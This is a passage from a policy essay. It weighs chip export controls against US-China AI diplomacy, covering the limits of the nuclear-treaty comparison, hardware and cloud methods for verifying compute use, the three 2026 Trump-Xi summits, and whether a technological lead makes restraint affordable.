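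American policy has also changed since 2024. Belfield expected Gulf countries to resent being denied chips until they regulated frontier AI. Instead, Washington approved large sales to them in exchange for security measures and investment. It also let China buy H200s subject to a 25 percent tariff. Each sale made without asking for AI safeguards will leave Washington with less to offer in exchange for those safeguards later.

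### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not accept the inspections, and Belfield adapts this part for chips.

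The comparison works well for supply, since enriched uranium and advanced chips are both hard to make. Belfield points out that chips come from fewer sources. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three.

The comparison with the nuclear treaty works much less well for politics. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty together because both already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted more countries to get them. An agreement among American allies that leaves out China would be closer in membership to CoCom, the Cold War group that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc.

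The bargain would also differ from that of the nuclear treaty, under which non-nuclear countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to build nuclear power stations. Inspectors can tell those two uses apart fairly well, because most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. No similar measurement distinguishes a data centre training a medical model from one training a model to attack computer networks. The leading AI countries would not make any promise comparable to disarmament either. Belfield acknowledges that critics could accuse the agreement, like the nuclear treaty, of unfairly dividing the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not.

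### How inspectors could check an agreement

Inspectors would need to know who owned advanced chips, where the chips were and what they were computing. For new American-designed chips, ownership is the easiest of these to establish, because few companies make the chips or buy them in bulk. But a register of owners would miss chips that smugglers had already moved, and it would miss Huawei's chips unless China reported them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests monitoring the few factories that make cutting-edge chips. They include SMIC's in China, so the plan would need Beijing's consent.

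Timing a chip's replies shows roughly where it is, which can help catch smugglers. Under an agreement that included China, though, inspectors would care more about whether the chip was in a declared data centre. Reply times are too imprecise to distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one across town.

Finding out what chips are computing is harder still. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 mechanisms that governments might use, including these five for monitoring:

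| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now | Leave out privately owned chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among several providers |
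| Monitoring of electricity use | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| A meter inside each chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

A meter would give the most direct evidence. In one design, 10,000 tiny security circuits spread across a chip would each count down an allowance of computation. They would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a sealed case would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

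Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get it into enough data centres. If they had started when Ansari's study appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that governments may not have them before chipmaking spreads to more countries. The study sets a realistic standard for the hardware, which, like IAEA inspections, need only reveal tampering. This is easier than preventing it.

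Even perfect meters would miss some important AI research, because an agreement would have to exempt small numbers of chips to avoid inspections of every university. Scher cites a finding that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that provide companies from embargoed countries with the equivalent of about 95 such servers.

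The gap is less serious than it sounds, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them properly takes more chips. But as techniques improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips would restrain AI less each year.

For this reason Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an agreement that would restrict AI research as well as chips. The study lists 28 ways to support such restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors stationed inside AI companies and software that reviews their code. Some have precedents. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory. No member has used that right,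 which suggests that governments are reluctant to demand such inspections even when a treaty allows them.

### The three summits of 2026

Until 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the American side talked mainly about misuse of AI, and the Chinese side criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry. Interest in talks revived in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks. On 24 April, a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing.

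The May summit produced no published agreement on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and a Chinese promise to address rare earth shortages, but doesn't mention AI or chips. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing.

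Xi's state visit to Washington in September achieved more. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both measures in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but used the term "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

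The White House also limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Belfield's proposal for an international agency to certify countries' AI rules is hard to reconcile with that position.

Before the third summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Then, on 16 November, BIS announced its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

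Trump said after the talks that the two sides had agreed on the need for at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so it is unclear how firmly either side is committed to it.

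Chips remained a source of conflict throughout. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the summit brought no breakthrough on export controls, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). His remark may have reassured Beijing that Washington would not tighten the rules again soon, but he did not offer to loosen them.

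Chip controls were therefore under discussion as a Chinese complaint, and the two governments had bargained over them in trade talks in 2025. There is no public sign that either government proposed exchanging chips for limits on AI.

### Does a lead make restraint affordable?

The best argument for combining chip controls with diplomacy is that a country well ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. If an American developer is only a month ahead and finds that its new model is dangerous, stopping for three months to fix it would let a less careful rival overtake it. With a year's lead, it could fix the model and still be ahead. Chip controls that lengthen the lead therefore give developers more time to deal with such problems. The leading country also has something to offer in negotiations, because its rival wants the technology.

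Belfield makes the first part of this argument, that a joint project by the United States and its allies would have a clearer lead and so less reason to rush. China Books Review's *Before parity* develops both parts. It recommends a policy of "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation", in which Washington would use a lead it expects to lose to set rules that would later bind China too. For example, whenever a new model crossed an agreed capability threshold, its developer would give defenders time to catch up, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models moved ahead. In exchange for Chinese restraint, the United States could offer important Chinese companies tightly controlled use of Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

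Anthropic's release of Mythos gives some support to the idea that a lead gives developers more time. In April the company limited the model to selected partners so that they could repair software first. About two months later, it released Fable, a model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind, and by that estimate the delay used up only part of the lead. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was also unusually good at hacking, the same spring. American companies worry about each other as well as about China, and export controls don't slow American competitors. To make longer delays practical, Washington would probably also need rules that applied to all American developers.

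There is less support for the idea that the US can use its lead to obtain Chinese restraint. Washington has used its controls to obtain tariff revenue, investment and a pause in Chinese restrictions on rare earths, but none of those deals required Chinese developers to test a model or delay its release. *Before parity* predicts that the two countries won't be able to have a credible conversation about governing AI until China has comparable capabilities, just as the Soviet Union first had to catch up in nuclear weapons. If that is right, the essay's own strategy has a problem, because controls that postpone parity also postpone the most important negotiations. The essay therefore proposes starting with modest principles, which is roughly what the leaders did in Shenzhen.

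### Does denial make agreement impossible?

Many Chinese policy analysts argue the opposite, according to Geopolitechs. They say that if Washington calls AI a contest with China and keeps tightening the supply of chips, its proposals for joint safety measures will look like another way to hold China back. Inspections would increase the suspicion. Checking a model thoroughly may require access to its weights, code and training data, and some Chinese experts fear that American inspectors would use this access to spy. Analysts also worry that Congress or a later president could abandon the deal after China had made real concessions.

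Some Chinese observers go further and say that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on restrictions when the lead is large. The timing in 2026 fits this claim, since American officials became more interested in talks as Chinese models came within several months of American ones. But Mythos had also just alarmed both governments, which could by itself explain the interest in talks.

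The second part of the argument is that denying chips to a rival speeds up the rival's own programme. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage by making their algorithms more efficient, and that smuggling weakens the controls further. On this view, China needs American chips less with each year of denial, so Washington has less to bargain with. Chinese models have become more efficient, but their developers would have wanted that anyway, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

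Chip controls have not stopped China from talking to the United States. In November 2024, two years after the first broad chip controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel with the controls still in place, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after Washington announced new ones. Loosening the controls did not bring an agreement either. Washington eased the rules on H200 sales in January, but the leaders signed nothing on AI in May.

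However, these agreements required little of either side, since none limited what either country could build or allowed inspectors into a data centre. Distrust would matter far more in negotiations over limits like those. Neither government has publicly proposed any, so the events of 2026 can't show whether chip controls would prevent such limits.

### Chips as something to trade

Washington's leverage from chip sales depends on how much China wants the chips. Chinese companies want more H200s than they can get, but their government has limited purchases, so an offer to sell more might not win much restraint. Beijing's threat of countermeasures in November suggests that access to computing power abroad could matter more to it than buying more H200s.

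Belfield suggests selling chips with restricted connections to other chips to countries that could not buy normal ones. These chips could run finished models for hospitals and banks but would be hard to combine for frontier training. The limit would have to be stricter than the H800's, which did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model.

Washington could also offer China better chips on condition that they contain a meter or a location check. China would probably be suspicious, as it was of the much weaker H20 in 2025. A security processor with a published design, which Ansari discusses as one option for metering, would let Chinese engineers look for hidden functions. They would still need a way to confirm that the chips they received matched the design, and American officials would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered the chips after delivery. The two governments could test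 both checks on a small shipment before writing a treaty.
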